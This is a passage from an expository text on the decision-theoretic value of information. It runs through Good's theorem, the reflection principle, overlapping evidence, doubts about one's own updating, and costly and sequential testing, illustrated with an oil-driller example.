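| | Final credence in green 0.7 | Final credence in green 0.18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 12.6 | −2.6 | 10 |
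| Do not drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger entry in each column | 12.6 | 0 | 12.6 |

The glimpse is worth 2.6 units to her, compared with 8.8 for seeing the strip clearly. In worse light, the glimpse might be worth nothing, like the 60% test.

### Skyrms's generalization

Skyrms noticed that Graves's result doesn't depend on rigidity. An agent may be in a situation so new that it can't name any partition through which its credences will change. Or it may make no observation and only think. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for credences that change through thought alone. In such cases Skyrms assumes only a form of M. The agent's present credence in a proposition, conditional on its final credence lying within a certain range, must lie within that same range.

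The proof has four steps. First, M implies that the agent's present credence in any proposition is equal to its expected future credence. For the driller, (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.18) = 0.44. Second, the best-act curve V is convex. Third, Jensen's inequality therefore applies, as it did in Ramsey's proof:

E[V(P_final)] ≥ V(E[P_final]) = V(P)

The right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is the average of the values the agent will assign to its best act once its credences have changed. The fourth step is to show that this average is also what the agent now expects to get by waiting, which again requires M.

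The theorem fails without the last step. In one of Skyrms's examples, a prisoner believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Suppose the experiment reveals how a fair coin landed, and he can then bet one unit at even odds on heads or tails. His final credence in heads is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so it averages to his present credence of 0.5. The inequality holds because he will be certain of winning a unit after the experiment, whereas choosing now is worth 0. But he will bet on the wrong side, so he now expects to lose a unit. M fails because his present credence in heads, conditional on ending up certain of heads, is 0.

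When an agent conditionalizes on a partition, M holds automatically. For example, the driller's credence in oil will be 0.73 if and only if the test is positive, and her credence in oil given a positive test is 0.73. The original theorem is therefore a special case of Skyrms's.

M also limits what an agent can expect from its own thinking. If an agent is certain that its credence in a proposition will end up at 0.9, its credence should already be 0.9. In Skyrms's words, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." An agent that thinks it might change its mind about something isn't yet certain of it. So an agent can't plan to think its way to a conclusion it would like.

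Over a long series of observations, M makes the agent's credences a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value, given the values so far, always equals the present one. By a standard theorem, such a sequence of credences converges to a limit with probability 1. If the agent keeps tossing a coin whose bias it doesn't know, the limit of its credence that the next toss will land heads serves as the coin's true chance of heads. Skyrms's version of the theorem for infinitely many free tests depends on this convergence.

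### Ulysses and the reflection principle

Condition M is a version of the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 as a requirement of rationality. The principle requires an agent's present credence in a proposition, conditional on its future credence in that proposition being x, to be x.

The best-known argument for the principle is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Skyrms's example of an agent that violates M is Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks near them are dangerous. Suppose his credence that the rocks are dangerous is 0.9 now, and he is certain it will be 0.05 after the song. For 0.90 units, a bookmaker can sell him a ticket that pays 1 unit if the rocks are dangerous, then buy it back after the song for 0.05. Ulysses loses 0.85 units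 whether or not the rocks are dangerous. Skyrms assumes that an agent has finitely many possible credences tomorrow and will know which of them it has. He shows that such an agent is safe from every series of bets of this kind if and only if it satisfies M.

This argument overgeneralizes when applied to Ulysses. He is right to think that the rocks are dangerous and that the song will change his mind. If he lowered his confidence in the danger now to match what the Sirens will make him believe, his credences would be worse. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) mentions such overgeneralization as one reason why arguments from bets made at different times are especially controversial. The sure loss shows that his present and future opinions conflict, but not which of them is at fault.

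The theorem fails for Ulysses too. Suppose that sailing close to the rocks gains him 5 units if they are harmless and loses him 50 if they are dangerous, and that keeping away is worth 0. With a credence of 0.9 in the danger, he values sailing close at −44.5 and keeps away. If the song lowered his credence to 0.05, he would value sailing close at 2.25 and sail in. By his present credence, he therefore expects to lose 44.5 units by listening and then deciding, even if the song costs nothing to hear. Skyrms's Ulysses arranges not to hear the song, and also to be unable to act on it if he does.

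Philosophers now widely agree that reflection is not a requirement on every change of belief. Forgetting and manipulation can change an agent's credences as much as evidence can, and an agent that expects such a change has no reason to defer to the result. Many philosophers therefore restrict the principle to changes that come from learning. This restriction is useful only if we can tell which changes come from learning. When an agent conditionalizes, we can look at the proposition it learned, but there may be no such proposition when it glimpses something by candlelight.

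### Learning as change that never does expected harm

The philosopher Simon Huttegger answered this in *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge* (2014). He proposed as a postulate that a genuine learning experience can't foreseeably lead an agent to make worse decisions than it could already have made, and he argued that the reflection principle follows. Skyrms had shown that an agent that satisfies reflection never expects to lose by waiting for the change. Huttegger's converse is that an agent satisfies reflection if it doesn't expect to lose by waiting, whatever decision it might face.

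A conditional bet shows why. Suppose the driller knows she gets overconfident by candlelight. Her present credence in oil, conditional on the glimpse leaving her with a credence of 0.7, is only 0.5. Someone offers her a bet that gains 40 units if there is oil and loses 60 if there is none, but is void unless her final credence in oil is 0.7. Before looking, she values the bet at (0.5 × 40) − (0.5 × 60) = −10 in the cases where it stands, so she would decline. If she looks first and her credence reaches 0.7, she will value it at (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 60) = 10 and accept. In all other cases the bet is void and her choice makes no difference. She therefore expects looking first to make her worse off in this decision, with no compensating benefit.

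The same construction gives a harmful decision for any violation of reflection, that is, whenever the agent doesn't fully trust its future opinion. This is because there is always a bet whose break-even credence lies between the agent's final credence and its current credence conditional on reaching that final credence. The construction assumes that the agent will know its final credence when it chooses. Without that assumption, weaker principles of trust are enough to prevent such harm in every decision.

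Huttegger (2017) also gives three derivations of the reflection principle for learning events in *Reflection*, a chapter of his book on rational learning. The first is the familiar Dutch book argument. The second treats credences as estimates of truth values and derives reflection from the aim of making them as accurate as possible. The third is the argument from the value of knowledge. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) extends the Dutch book and value of knowledge arguments to the general, measure-theoretic setting, which also covers infinite sets of possibilities.

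Skyrms and Huttegger use these results to say what counts as learning. An agent should regard a coming change in its credences as learning if and only if it would be willing to undergo the change whatever decision it faced next. The change from seeing the strip by candlelight passes this test if the driller trusts her eyes. Changes caused by the Sirens' song, hallucinogenic drugs or blows to the head fail it. The agent doesn't need to know how the change will come about, so the test suits experiences that the agent can't put into words.

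If learning is defined this way, then by definition an agent never expects it to do harm. The substantial claim is that two conditions that look different, one about trusting one's future opinions and the other about decisions, rule out the same changes of belief.

The test also depends on the agent's current beliefs. If Ulysses trusted the Sirens, he would satisfy M, and by this test he would have to regard their song as a learning experience. So passing the test means that an agent has reason to welcome a change given what it now believes, but it doesn't guarantee that the change will bring the agent nearer the truth.

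Pettigrew thinks the test works well for drugs and blows to the head but sets too high a standard in general. Someone who glances at a clock with no markings rules out most possible times, and what she comes to believe about the time is true. She has surely learned something, yet for certain bets she would do better not to look. Huttegger replies in *Superconditioning* (2024) that such cases may not be learning situations overall, although they have some evidential aspects. One of his reasons is that they would let an agent set up an inquiry bound to push its opinion in the direction it wanted. He doesn't regard his reasons as decisive.

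Pettigrew's objection seems right about the ordinary meaning of "learning". A single unfavourable bet is enough for a glance to fail the test, yet it is odd to say that someone learns nothing from a glance that would help with nearly every other decision. The objection matters less for the theorem, because an agent deciding whether to look needs to trust the change in its beliefs only for the decisions it might actually face.

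### When a change could have come from conditionalization

Another way to assess a change of belief is to ask whether an agent with credences in more propositions could have reached the same credences by conditionalizing. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that, with finitely many possibilities, conditionalization can represent a shift from one set of credences to another as long as no possibility with a credence of 0 gets a positive one.

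This is a very weak condition. Suppose that a blow to the head raises the driller's credence in oil from 0.4 to 0.6. Conditionalizing on a signal that always appears if there is oil, and appears four times in nine if there isn't, would have had the same effect, although she received no such signal.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, gets a stronger condition by considering all the credences an agent might end up with, not just those it actually adopts. He proves that conditionalization on some partition can represent the whole set of possible shifts if and only if the present credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. The agent need not be able to express or even understand the members of this partition.

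One half of the proof is the familiar fact that conditional probabilities average to the unconditional one. The other half constructs the partition by labelling each set of later credences. In the candlelight example, the two possible later credences in oil are about 0.55 and 0.25, each with weight 0.5. Multiplying the later credences by their weights gives a joint distribution over states and labels.

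| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 0.276 | 0.124 | 0.4 |
| No oil | 0.224 | 0.376 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The totals on the right are the driller's present credences. Conditionalizing on label 1 gives a credence in oil of 0.276 / 0.5, or about 0.55, and conditionalizing on label 2 gives about 0.25. The labels serve in place of the proposition she lacks, a description of exactly how the strip looked.

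By contrast, suppose that the driller is about to meet a salesman who will talk her credence in oil up to either 0.5 or 0.6. No weighted average of these is 0.4, her present credence, so no partition can represent the change. She should avoid the meeting if she will then be offered a bet that gains 55 units when there is oil and loses 45 when there is none, because she now values the bet at −5 but will accept it whichever credence the salesman leaves her with. Pettigrew notes that whenever the present credences are not an average of the possible later ones, there is a choice between two acts in which one has the higher expected value on the present credences and the other has the higher expected value on all the later ones.

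Huttegger uses the theorem to narrow a disagreement between Jeffrey and the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent, which never mistakes its evidence, would always conditionalize, and that Jeffrey's rule was advice for fallible agents. But if a Jeffrey conditioner's credences meet the averaging condition, some ideal agent that conditionalizes has the same credences throughout. Skyrms had earlier imagined an automaton whose engineer sees its probabilities shift without any proposition to explain the change, while the automaton is conditionalizing in its machine language. Huttegger's theorem gives the exact condition under which such an automaton is possible.

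However, the averaging condition is weaker than M. The prisoner with the worm in his brain meets it, as long as the model includes only propositions about the coin, since 0.5 is the average of 1 and 0. Heads is certain given the proposition that labels his shift to credence 1 in heads, but he actually becomes certain of heads only when the coin has landed tails. Huttegger accepts that the propositions in his construction may be mere mathematical artefacts. He therefore treats representability by conditionalization as necessary but not sufficient for a change to count as genuine learning.

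## Unclear evidence and agents who doubt their own updating

When the driller reads the geologist's test, she learns something true that rules out every other result she might have learned. Good's proof needs both features. Pettigrew defines them with an evidence function, which assigns to each state the strongest proposition the agent would learn there. Evidence is factive if the proposition assigned to each state is true in that state, and partitional if the assigned propositions form a partition. An instrument that always picked out the wrong member of a partition would give evidence that is partitional but not factive. Evidence is factive but not partitional if each answer is true when given but the possible answers overlap.

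### True answers that overlap

Pettigrew illustrates overlapping answers with a man who has a handkerchief in his pocket. It is rose, teal or ochre, and an agent gives each colour a credence of 1/3. If the agent asks the colour, the man will answer "rose or teal" when the handkerchief is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. The agent can then take a bet that gains 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it is not.

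Without asking, the agent values the bet at (3 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −1/3, so it would decline. If it hears "rose or teal" and conditionalizes, its credence in teal rises to 1/2, so it values the bet at 0.5 and accepts. The same happens if it hears "teal or ochre".

| | Rose | Teal | Ochre | Expected utility now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the bet | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1/3 |
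| Credence in teal after asking | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Ask, then choose | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1/3 |

The man's answer is always true, but either answer would lead the agent to accept a bet it now rejects, so the agent would pay up to 1/3 of a unit to avoid asking. Good's proof fails here because it counts each state once, dividing that state's contribution among the possible results, whereas this agent counts teal under both answers. After hearing "teal or ochre", it gives teal a credence of 1/2, although the man never gives that answer when the handkerchief is teal.

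One might reply that the agent should conditionalize on the fact that the man gave this answer, not only on the answer itself. If it knows how he chooses his answers, "teal or ochre" will then make it certain of ochre, and it will decline the bet. It will accept only after "rose or teal", so asking will be worth 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3 of a unit. This reply works if the agent can tell exactly what evidence it has received, as someone listening to an answer usually can.

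### A clock without markings

In the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of the unmarked clock, the agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. The clock has no numbers and a single hand, which points to one of the twelve hour positions. A glance narrows the position down only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 2, the agent learns that the hand is at 1, 2 or 3. If it knew that this was exactly what it had learned, it could work out that the hand is at 2. But for all it can tell, the hand is at 3 and its evidence is that the hand is at 2, 3 or 4.

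Suppose the agent gives each position the same credence, and can win $1 million by choosing correctly between "1 to 6" and "7 to 12". Without looking, it has an even chance of winning. If it looks, its evidence leaves three positions open, and at least two of them are in the correct half, so it is certain to win. For example, if the hand is at 6, the agent learns that the hand is at 5, 6 or 7, and chooses "1 to 6".

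Now suppose the agent chooses between "even" and "odd", an example Pettigrew takes from Nilanjan Das. If the hand is at 2, two of the three positions left open are odd, so the agent chooses "odd" and wins nothing. The agent guesses wrong in the same way wherever the hand is. Looking lowers its expected payoff from $500,000 to $0, though the glance and what the agent learns from it are the same as before.

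The value of false evidence can also depend on the decision. In another of Pettigrew's examples, an investigator thinks that a company's chief executive, finance chief and operations chief are equally likely to have committed a fraud. She can question the chief executive's loyal assistant, who knows who did it. The assistant will name the culprit unless it is the chief executive, in which case the answer will be "one of the other two".

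| | Chief executive | Finance chief | Operations chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, act 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| First decision, act 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second decision, act 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second decision, act 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first decision, the lie does no harm because both acts are worth the same if the chief executive is guilty. Questioning the assistant raises the investigator's expected utility from about 2.33 to 2.67. In the second decision, questioning the assistant lowers her expected utility from 0 to −1/3, because whatever the assistant says will persuade her that the chief executive is innocent.

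### What can replace the partition

The economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that evidence can overlap without ever doing expected harm. As Pettigrew reports his result, it is enough for the evidence to meet three conditions:

- It is factive.
- It is positively introspectible: if the agent learns something, it also learns that its evidence entails it.
- It is nested: any two propositions the agent might learn are either incompatible, or one of them entails the other.

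An agent that plans to conditionalize on such evidence never expects to lose by looking, whatever its credences and the decision it faces. The clock fails the last two conditions. "1, 2 or 3" and "2, 3 or 4" overlap, but neither entails the other. And if the hand is at 2, the agent's evidence rules out 4 but leaves open 3, where its evidence would not rule out 4.

For an example that meets all three conditions, suppose the driller can inspect some rock. If there is oil, she will see a sign that makes her certain of it. If there is none, she will see nothing unusual and keep her credence of 0.4 in oil, because she will not realize that the missing sign is evidence. She will learn either "oil" or the trivial proposition "oil or no oil", and the first entails the second. She will drill in both cases, so inspecting the rock is worth nothing to her. Her neighbour, who would lose 100 units on a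 dry well, will drill only if he sees the sign. Inspecting the rock is worth 0.4 × 70 = 28 units to him, so neither of them expects to lose by inspecting it.

Philosophers discuss evidence with this structure when writing about scepticism. On some views, a person in ordinary circumstances has evidence that rules out a sceptical scenario, such as one in which nobody else has a mind, but a person in that scenario has evidence that leaves both possibilities open.

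Geanakoplos's conditions concern evidence that takes the form of propositions. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) instead look for a condition on the agent's present and later credences. They ask when an agent should defer to an expert, who can be the agent's own later self. They propose that the agent defers to an expert if, for any decision, it would be at least as willing to base the choice on the expert's credences as on its own.

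The reflection principle guarantees this but is stronger than necessary. Suppose an agent is undecided between states a and b, and its later credence in a will be 0.9 if a is true and 0.2 if b is true. Its present credence in a, conditional on its later credence being 0.9, is 1, because it will have that later credence only if a is true. This violates reflection, which requires the conditional credence to be 0.9. The later credences are still closer to the truth than the present ones in both states, so the agent has no reason to object to using them. Dorst and colleagues call such a later self modest because it is unsure what its own credences are.

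The condition they find is called Total Trust. For any quantity X that depends on the state, and any threshold t, it requires

E(X | my later expectation of X is at least t) ≥ t

In Pettigrew's example, X is the rainfall in Santiago next May. The agent should now expect at least 5 mm of rain on the supposition that it will later expect at least 5 mm.

Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds if and only if looking never does expected harm in any decision. The reason is easiest to see with two acts. Let A be the act the agent would choose now, B the alternative, and X the utility of B minus that of A. After looking, the agent switches to B only if it then expects X to be positive. By Total Trust, if the agent now supposes that it will switch, it also expects X to be positive, so it expects any switch to be an improvement.

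Conversely, suppose that Total Trust fails for some X and t, and that the agent can choose between X and a sure payment very slightly below t. After looking, it will choose X exactly when it then expects X to be worth at least t, but it now expects X to be worth less than the payment in those cases. It would do better to take the payment without looking. In the handkerchief case, for example, the agent is certain that it will later value the bet at 0.5, but it now values the bet at −1/3.

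Dorst, in *Evidence*, had proposed a similar principle that applies only to credences in propositions. Roughly, an agent should be at least 70% confident of something on the supposition that it will later be at least 70% confident of it. He conjectured that this was also equivalent to never expecting harm, but a computer search found a counterexample. An agent has credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 in three states, where an act is worth 29, −3 and −13 respectively. The agent now values the act at −0.26, but will value it at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6 after looking. It satisfies Dorst's principle, yet looking would lead it to choose an act it now rejects.

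Total Trust is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every decision. An agent looking at the unmarked clock violates Total Trust because of the bet on even and odd, but should still look before betting on which half of the dial the hand is in.

### Two ways to calculate the value of looking

When the possible pieces of evidence overlap, there is also more than one way to define the expected utility of looking. Let Eₛ be what the agent would learn in state s, and aₛ the act it would then choose. Pettigrew follows Hosiasson, Blackwell and Good in using the agent's present credences to evaluate the acts:

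Σₛ P(s) × U(aₛ, s)

Skyrms, Huttegger and Nielsen use a different formula, which averages the values the agent will assign to its acts once it has looked:

Σₛ P(s) × Σᵥ P(v | Eₛ) × U(aₛ, v)

Here v also runs over the states. The two formulas agree whenever the evidence is factive and partitional and the agent conditionalizes, so the choice between them makes no difference to the original theorem.

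Pettigrew separates them with a small version of the clock. Four equally likely states are arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent learns that it is in that state or one of the two next to it. It can bet on "odd" or "even", gaining 4 units if it is right and losing 6 if it is wrong, or decline to bet. Without looking, it values each bet at −1 and declines.

In state 1, the agent learns that it is in state 4, 1 or 2. Its credence in "even" rises to 2/3, so it values that bet at (2/3 × 4) − (1/3 × 6) = 2/3. It takes the bet and loses 6 units. It also makes the wrong bet in every other state. The formula Pettigrew prefers gives looking an expected utility of −6. The other formula gives +2/3, because the agent will always think it has found a good bet after looking.

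Pettigrew's formula seems the better guide for an agent deciding whether to look, since this agent can foresee that looking will leave it 6 units worse off. The two formulas agree under Skyrms's condition M, which rules out cases like the prisoner with the worm in his brain.

### Which plan for updating is best?

So far, the agent has conditionalized on what it learned, even when doing so was harmful. An updating plan specifies the credences the agent will adopt in each state. The best plan would make the agent certain of the truth in every state, but an agent without complete evidence cannot follow it. A plan is available only if it specifies the same credences for any two states in which the agent would have the same evidence.

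Peter Brown proved in 1976 that, if the evidence is factive and partitional, conditionalizing has at least as high an expected utility as any other available plan. Each available plan leads the driller to one act after a positive test and one after a negative test. Conditionalizing leads her to the act with the larger entry in each column of the table used in Good's proof, so no other plan can have a higher total.

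In other cases, conditionalizing on what the agent learned may not be the best plan. As Pettigrew explains, Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2017 that the best plan is then to conditionalize on the fact that the agent received that evidence. This generalizes the reply to the handkerchief case. It works because the agent receives exactly one body of evidence in every state. The propositions about which evidence it received therefore form a partition, even when the pieces of evidence overlap, and Good's theorem applies to them.

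In the clock example, Schoenfield's plan requires the agent to become certain that the hand is at 2 when it receives the evidence "1, 2 or 3", because it receives that evidence only when the hand is at 2. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent could follow this plan. To do so, it would apparently have to identify its own evidence, which it cannot do in Williamson's example. But conditionalizing on "1, 2 or 3" may also require the agent to know that this is its evidence, in which case conditionalization is no easier to follow.

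### Doubting one's own updating

An agent may know the best plan and still doubt that it will follow that plan. Good's proof assumes that the agent has no such doubt and is sure to choose the best act afterwards. The prisoner with the worm in his brain expects not to conditionalize. Skyrms also imagines a compulsive loser, who conditionalizes correctly but then chooses the act with the lowest expected utility.

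Suppose the driller expects to become a compulsive loser if she takes the 80% test, but not if she decides now. After the test, she would leave the oil in the ground if the result was positive and drill if it was negative. Testing first would have an expected utility of −8.8, compared with 10 for drilling now, so she should refuse the test.

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that much more ordinary doubts can justify refusing information. Good's proof depends on the agent being certain that it will conditionalize, not on whether it actually does. An agent that always conditionalizes may still have reason to doubt that it will next time.

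Neth thinks that most agents should have some doubt about whether they will conditionalize. Psychologists have found that people often ignore base rates, or think that a fair coin is due to land tails after landing heads. A stroke could also impair someone's reasoning, and Neth notes that any physical agent, including an AI system, might malfunction. An agent that was certain it would conditionalize, and did so, would remain certain even after learning that it had taken a drug that impairs reasoning. Arguments such as Brown's don't rule out this doubt, because they show at most that an agent should plan to conditionalize, and an agent can doubt that it will carry out its plan, just as someone can plan to run ten kilometres while thinking that they might not finish.

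In Neth's main example, Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She can decline to bet, stake 1 unit at even odds on either side, or make a bet that gains 2 units if she is right and loses 10 if she is wrong. She can see the first toss before choosing. If it lands heads, conditionalization would give her a credence of 2/3 that the second will too. She would then make the even bet on heads, which has an expected value of 1/3 of a unit.

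Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact and become more than 90% confident of a second heads. (Neth uses exactly 90%, at which the two bets on heads tie.) She would then make the very risky bet. By the credences she now thinks correct, that bet is worth (2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 10) = −2. The case in which the first toss lands tails is similar. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth

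(1 − ε) × 1/3 − 2ε

This is negative if ε is greater than 1/7. Ann should then refuse to look, even though the toss is relevant to her bet, looking costs nothing, and she maximizes expected utility.

Neth (2023) gives marking students' papers as an everyday example. A teacher who sees that a paper is by George may remember that George got an A on his first one. This is some evidence that the new paper is good, so a teacher who is certain that they will conditionalize might have reason to look at the name. But a teacher who suspects that they would give George's earlier grade too much weight may do better to mark the paper without knowing who wrote it. Neth calls this preference for anonymous marking "perfectly rational, even laudable", and suggests that similar doubts may explain why some people refuse medical tests, avoid checking their investments every day, or won't listen to a manipulative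 person who tells only the truth. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, the dissertation in which Neth discusses the marking example, also applies the argument to an AI system that a human can switch off.

Neth also proves two general results, both assuming that, given what the agent learns, its mistakes in updating are independent of which act is actually best. First, if the agent gives any positive probability to not conditionalizing, it should refuse free information before at least one possible decision. The proof uses a conditional bet like the one offered to the driller who gets overconfident by candlelight. Second, doubt about updating can never make information worth more than Good's formula implies. Without the independence assumption, a departure from conditionalization could be an improvement, as it would be for a clairvoyant who saw the first toss and correctly foresaw the second.

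The first result doesn't imply that a small doubt matters in most decisions. Suppose the driller thinks there is a probability ε that she will read the 80% test backwards and drill only after a negative result. Testing first is then worth 18.8(1 − ε) − 8.8ε. She expects 10 units from drilling now, so she still prefers to test first unless ε is above about 0.32.

Neth thinks the argument weakens a common objection to rival theories of choice, which is that they sometimes require an agent to refuse free information. Expected utility theory sometimes requires this too, but for a different reason. Ann refuses because she fears making a mistake. The cautious driller who maximizes risk-weighted utility refuses the 75% test even when she is certain she will update correctly and choose as her theory recommends. Someone who thinks only a fear of error could justify refusing free information can therefore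 accept Neth's argument and still object to the rival theory.

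## Costly information and when to stop gathering it

The theorem covers only free information, but the calculation behind it also shows whether information is worth its price. The agent works out the value of the information as before and buys it if that value is greater than the price. The geologist's 80% test is worth 8.8 units to the driller, so she should buy it at a price of 2 and refuse it at a price of 10. This comparison assumes that the fee lowers the utility of every outcome by the same amount. That assumption fails for Kelly's gambler, who minds a loss more when he is poor, so he has to subtract the fee from his wealth in each outcome before averaging the utilities.

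The cost of a test also includes what the agent could have gained by doing something else. If a test with a fee of 2 keeps the driller's rig idle for a week in which it could have earned 3 units elsewhere, the test costs her 5. She should also compare the test with others she could buy. The 90% test is worth 13.4 units to her, but if it costs 7, the 80% test costs 2, and she can buy only one, she should buy the 80% test, which leaves her with a gain of 6.8 rather than 6.4. For the same reason, Pettigrew says that an agent should stop an inquiry when some other available act has a higher expected utility, even if that act is making a sandwich. In his example, a detective is right to abandon a search through 24 hours of CCTV footage after learning that DNA testing is cheap.

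### The most that information can be worth

The driller can reject some offers without knowing how accurate the test is, because no signal about the oil can be worth more to her than the 18 units that perfect information is worth. The general formula for this ceiling, the expected value of perfect information, is

EVPI = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ EU(a)

The University of Illinois' *ECE 307* lectures on engineering decisions describe the source of such information as a clairvoyant whose forecasts are always correct. The ceiling holds because someone who already knows the state has no use for a signal about it. It applies only to information about the states in the formula, so a forecast of next year's oil price could be worth more than 18 units to the driller if her utilities depended on that price.

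For an agent choosing between two acts, the expected value of perfect information is the probability that the act it currently favours is wrong, multiplied by the average loss if it is. The driller plans to drill, but she gives a dry plot a probability of 0.6 and would lose 30 units on a dry well. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 units to her, and no test of the plot can be worth more.

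Ramsey turned this relation around in "Truth and Probability" and used the price of information to measure belief. A traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows which road to take, but he can see someone across the fields whom he could ask. How far he is willing to walk to ask shows how much he doubts his opinion. Wagenmakers, in *Ramsey's Farmer*, gives the example distances. The traveller's hotel is a distance d along one of two roads. If she takes the wrong one, she walks d, discovers her mistake and walks 2d back, for a total of 3d. A farmer who knows the way stands at a distance f from the junction, so asking him first makes the total 2f + d. If p is her credence in the road she favours, guessing and asking are equally good when

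p × d + (1 − p) × 3d = 2f + d

which simplifies to f = (1 − p) × d. If the hotel is 5 km away and she would walk at most 1 km to the farmer, her doubt is 0.2 and her credence is 0.8.

This method assumes that she minds every kilometre equally and that the observer knows which road she would otherwise take. The second condition also matters for the driller. She would pay up to 18 units for perfect information at a credence of 0.4, when she would otherwise drill, and also at about 0.26, when she would otherwise leave the plot alone. She would pay most, 21 units, at a credence of 0.3, where the two acts are equally good. An agent will therefore pay most for information when it is most undecided about what to do, which need not be when its credence is closest to one half.

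### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce analyzed research in economic terms half a century before Ramsey, in his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (1879). According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), the note deals with how much time or effort to devote to each of several research processes, given how the cost of a result depends on its exactness. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, points to the note's graphs and ratio of marginal utilities, and thinks there is a case for calling it the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

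Peirce treated the problem as a practical one. In a manuscript transcribed on FromThePage, an online archive, he complains that proposed hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing each of them is very costly. *§23. Economy of Research* (2004) sets out his principles. As knowledge of a subject becomes fuller and more precise, each further improvement adds less value and costs more, so there is always a point beyond which more precision is not worth its cost. Some subjects are not worth starting at all. A researcher with several studies should start with the one that returns most for its cost, continue until it returns no more than starting the next would, and then carry on both at rates that keep their returns equal.

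Peirce thought it was obvious that each addition to knowledge is worth less than the one before. His rule for dividing effort depends on this, and it is often true, but it isn't true of the driller's tests.

### Buying the same test again

Suppose she can order several 80% tests for 2 units each, but must choose the number in advance. The tests' errors are independent given the state of the plot.

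| Number of tests | Value of information | Added by the last test | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The amounts that successive tests add must shrink in the long run, because none is negative and their sum cannot exceed 18. At most nine tests, for example, could each add 2 units or more. But the amounts need not shrink at every step, and here the third test adds more than the second.

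As before, the second test matters only if the first was negative. The third matters only if the first two disagreed, which has a probability of 0.32. Her credence is then 0.4 again, so another test is worth 8.8, as the first was. The third test therefore adds 0.32 × 8.8, or about 2.8, in expected value.

If she stopped buying tests when the next one added less than its price, she would buy just one, because the second adds only 1.6 units. She would do better to buy three, because the second and third together add 4.4 units and cost 4.

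Two signals are substitutes if together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values, and complements if they are worth more. The first two 80% tests are substitutes, since each is worth 8.8 units alone and the pair is worth 10.4. Two 60% tests are complements. One alone is worth nothing to the driller, but two negative results would lower her credence to about 0.23 and stop her drilling, so the pair is worth 2.0. The same signals can also change from substitutes to complements, or the reverse, as she gathers information. Once she has taken one 80% test, two more would add 1.6 each if taken alone but 4.4 if taken together, so they are now complements.

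Peirce made the same distinction. He wrote that when one kind of knowledge can replace another, researchers will investigate each less but do more research in total. When two kinds are useful only in combination, they will pursue both until there is little or no profit in the less profitable one.

Double-checking is an extreme case of substitution. Pettigrew's example is someone who locks a door, tries the handle, walks away and then goes back to try it again. The two results are so closely correlated that the second can hardly change the person's confidence, but it may still be worth having if a burglary would be very costly and the walk back is short. He distinguishes this from checking again because memory has faded. Someone who packed a jar of sauce three days ago may have been 99% sure then that they had packed it and only 90% sure now, and opening the suitcase restores their lost confidence.

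### Deciding after each result

The driller can do better still if she sees each result before deciding whether to pay for the next test. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this kind of problem, known as sequential sampling, in the 1940s. At every credence p, she compares stopping with paying the price c for one more test and then continuing as well as possible:

W(p) = max[V(p), −c + P(positive) × W(p₊) + P(negative) × W(p₋)]

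V is her best-act curve, p₊ and p₋ are her credences after a positive and a negative result, and W(p) is the value of her position, counting only future costs. A positive and a negative result cancel out, so her credence depends only on the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. With a price of 2, the solution is as follows.

| Positives minus negatives | Credence in oil | Value of stopping | Value of testing again |
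|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.04 | 0 | −1.2 |
| −1 | 0.14 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 10 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 61.4 | 59.8 |

She should therefore keep testing until one kind of result is two ahead of the other, then drill if the positives lead and leave the plot alone if the negatives do. On average this takes about 2.9 tests and costs 5.9 units. Her decision is worth 25.3 before those costs and 19.4 after them. Ordering three tests in advance would leave her with 17.2, because she would sometimes pay for a third result when the first two had already determined her choice.

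The credences at which she should test always form a single interval. She should drill above it and leave the plot alone below it. The expected utility of every complete plan for testing and acting is linear in p, so W is convex for the same reason as V. W therefore meets the line for drilling only along a single stretch ending at p = 1, and the line for not drilling only along a single stretch starting at p = 0. Lowering the price of a test widens the interval between these stretches. At a price of 1, the driller should also test again at a credence of 0.04, and give up only when the negatives are three ahead. She should still drill when the positives are two ahead. The rule is asymmetric because she loses 70 units by missing oil but only 30 by drilling a dry well.

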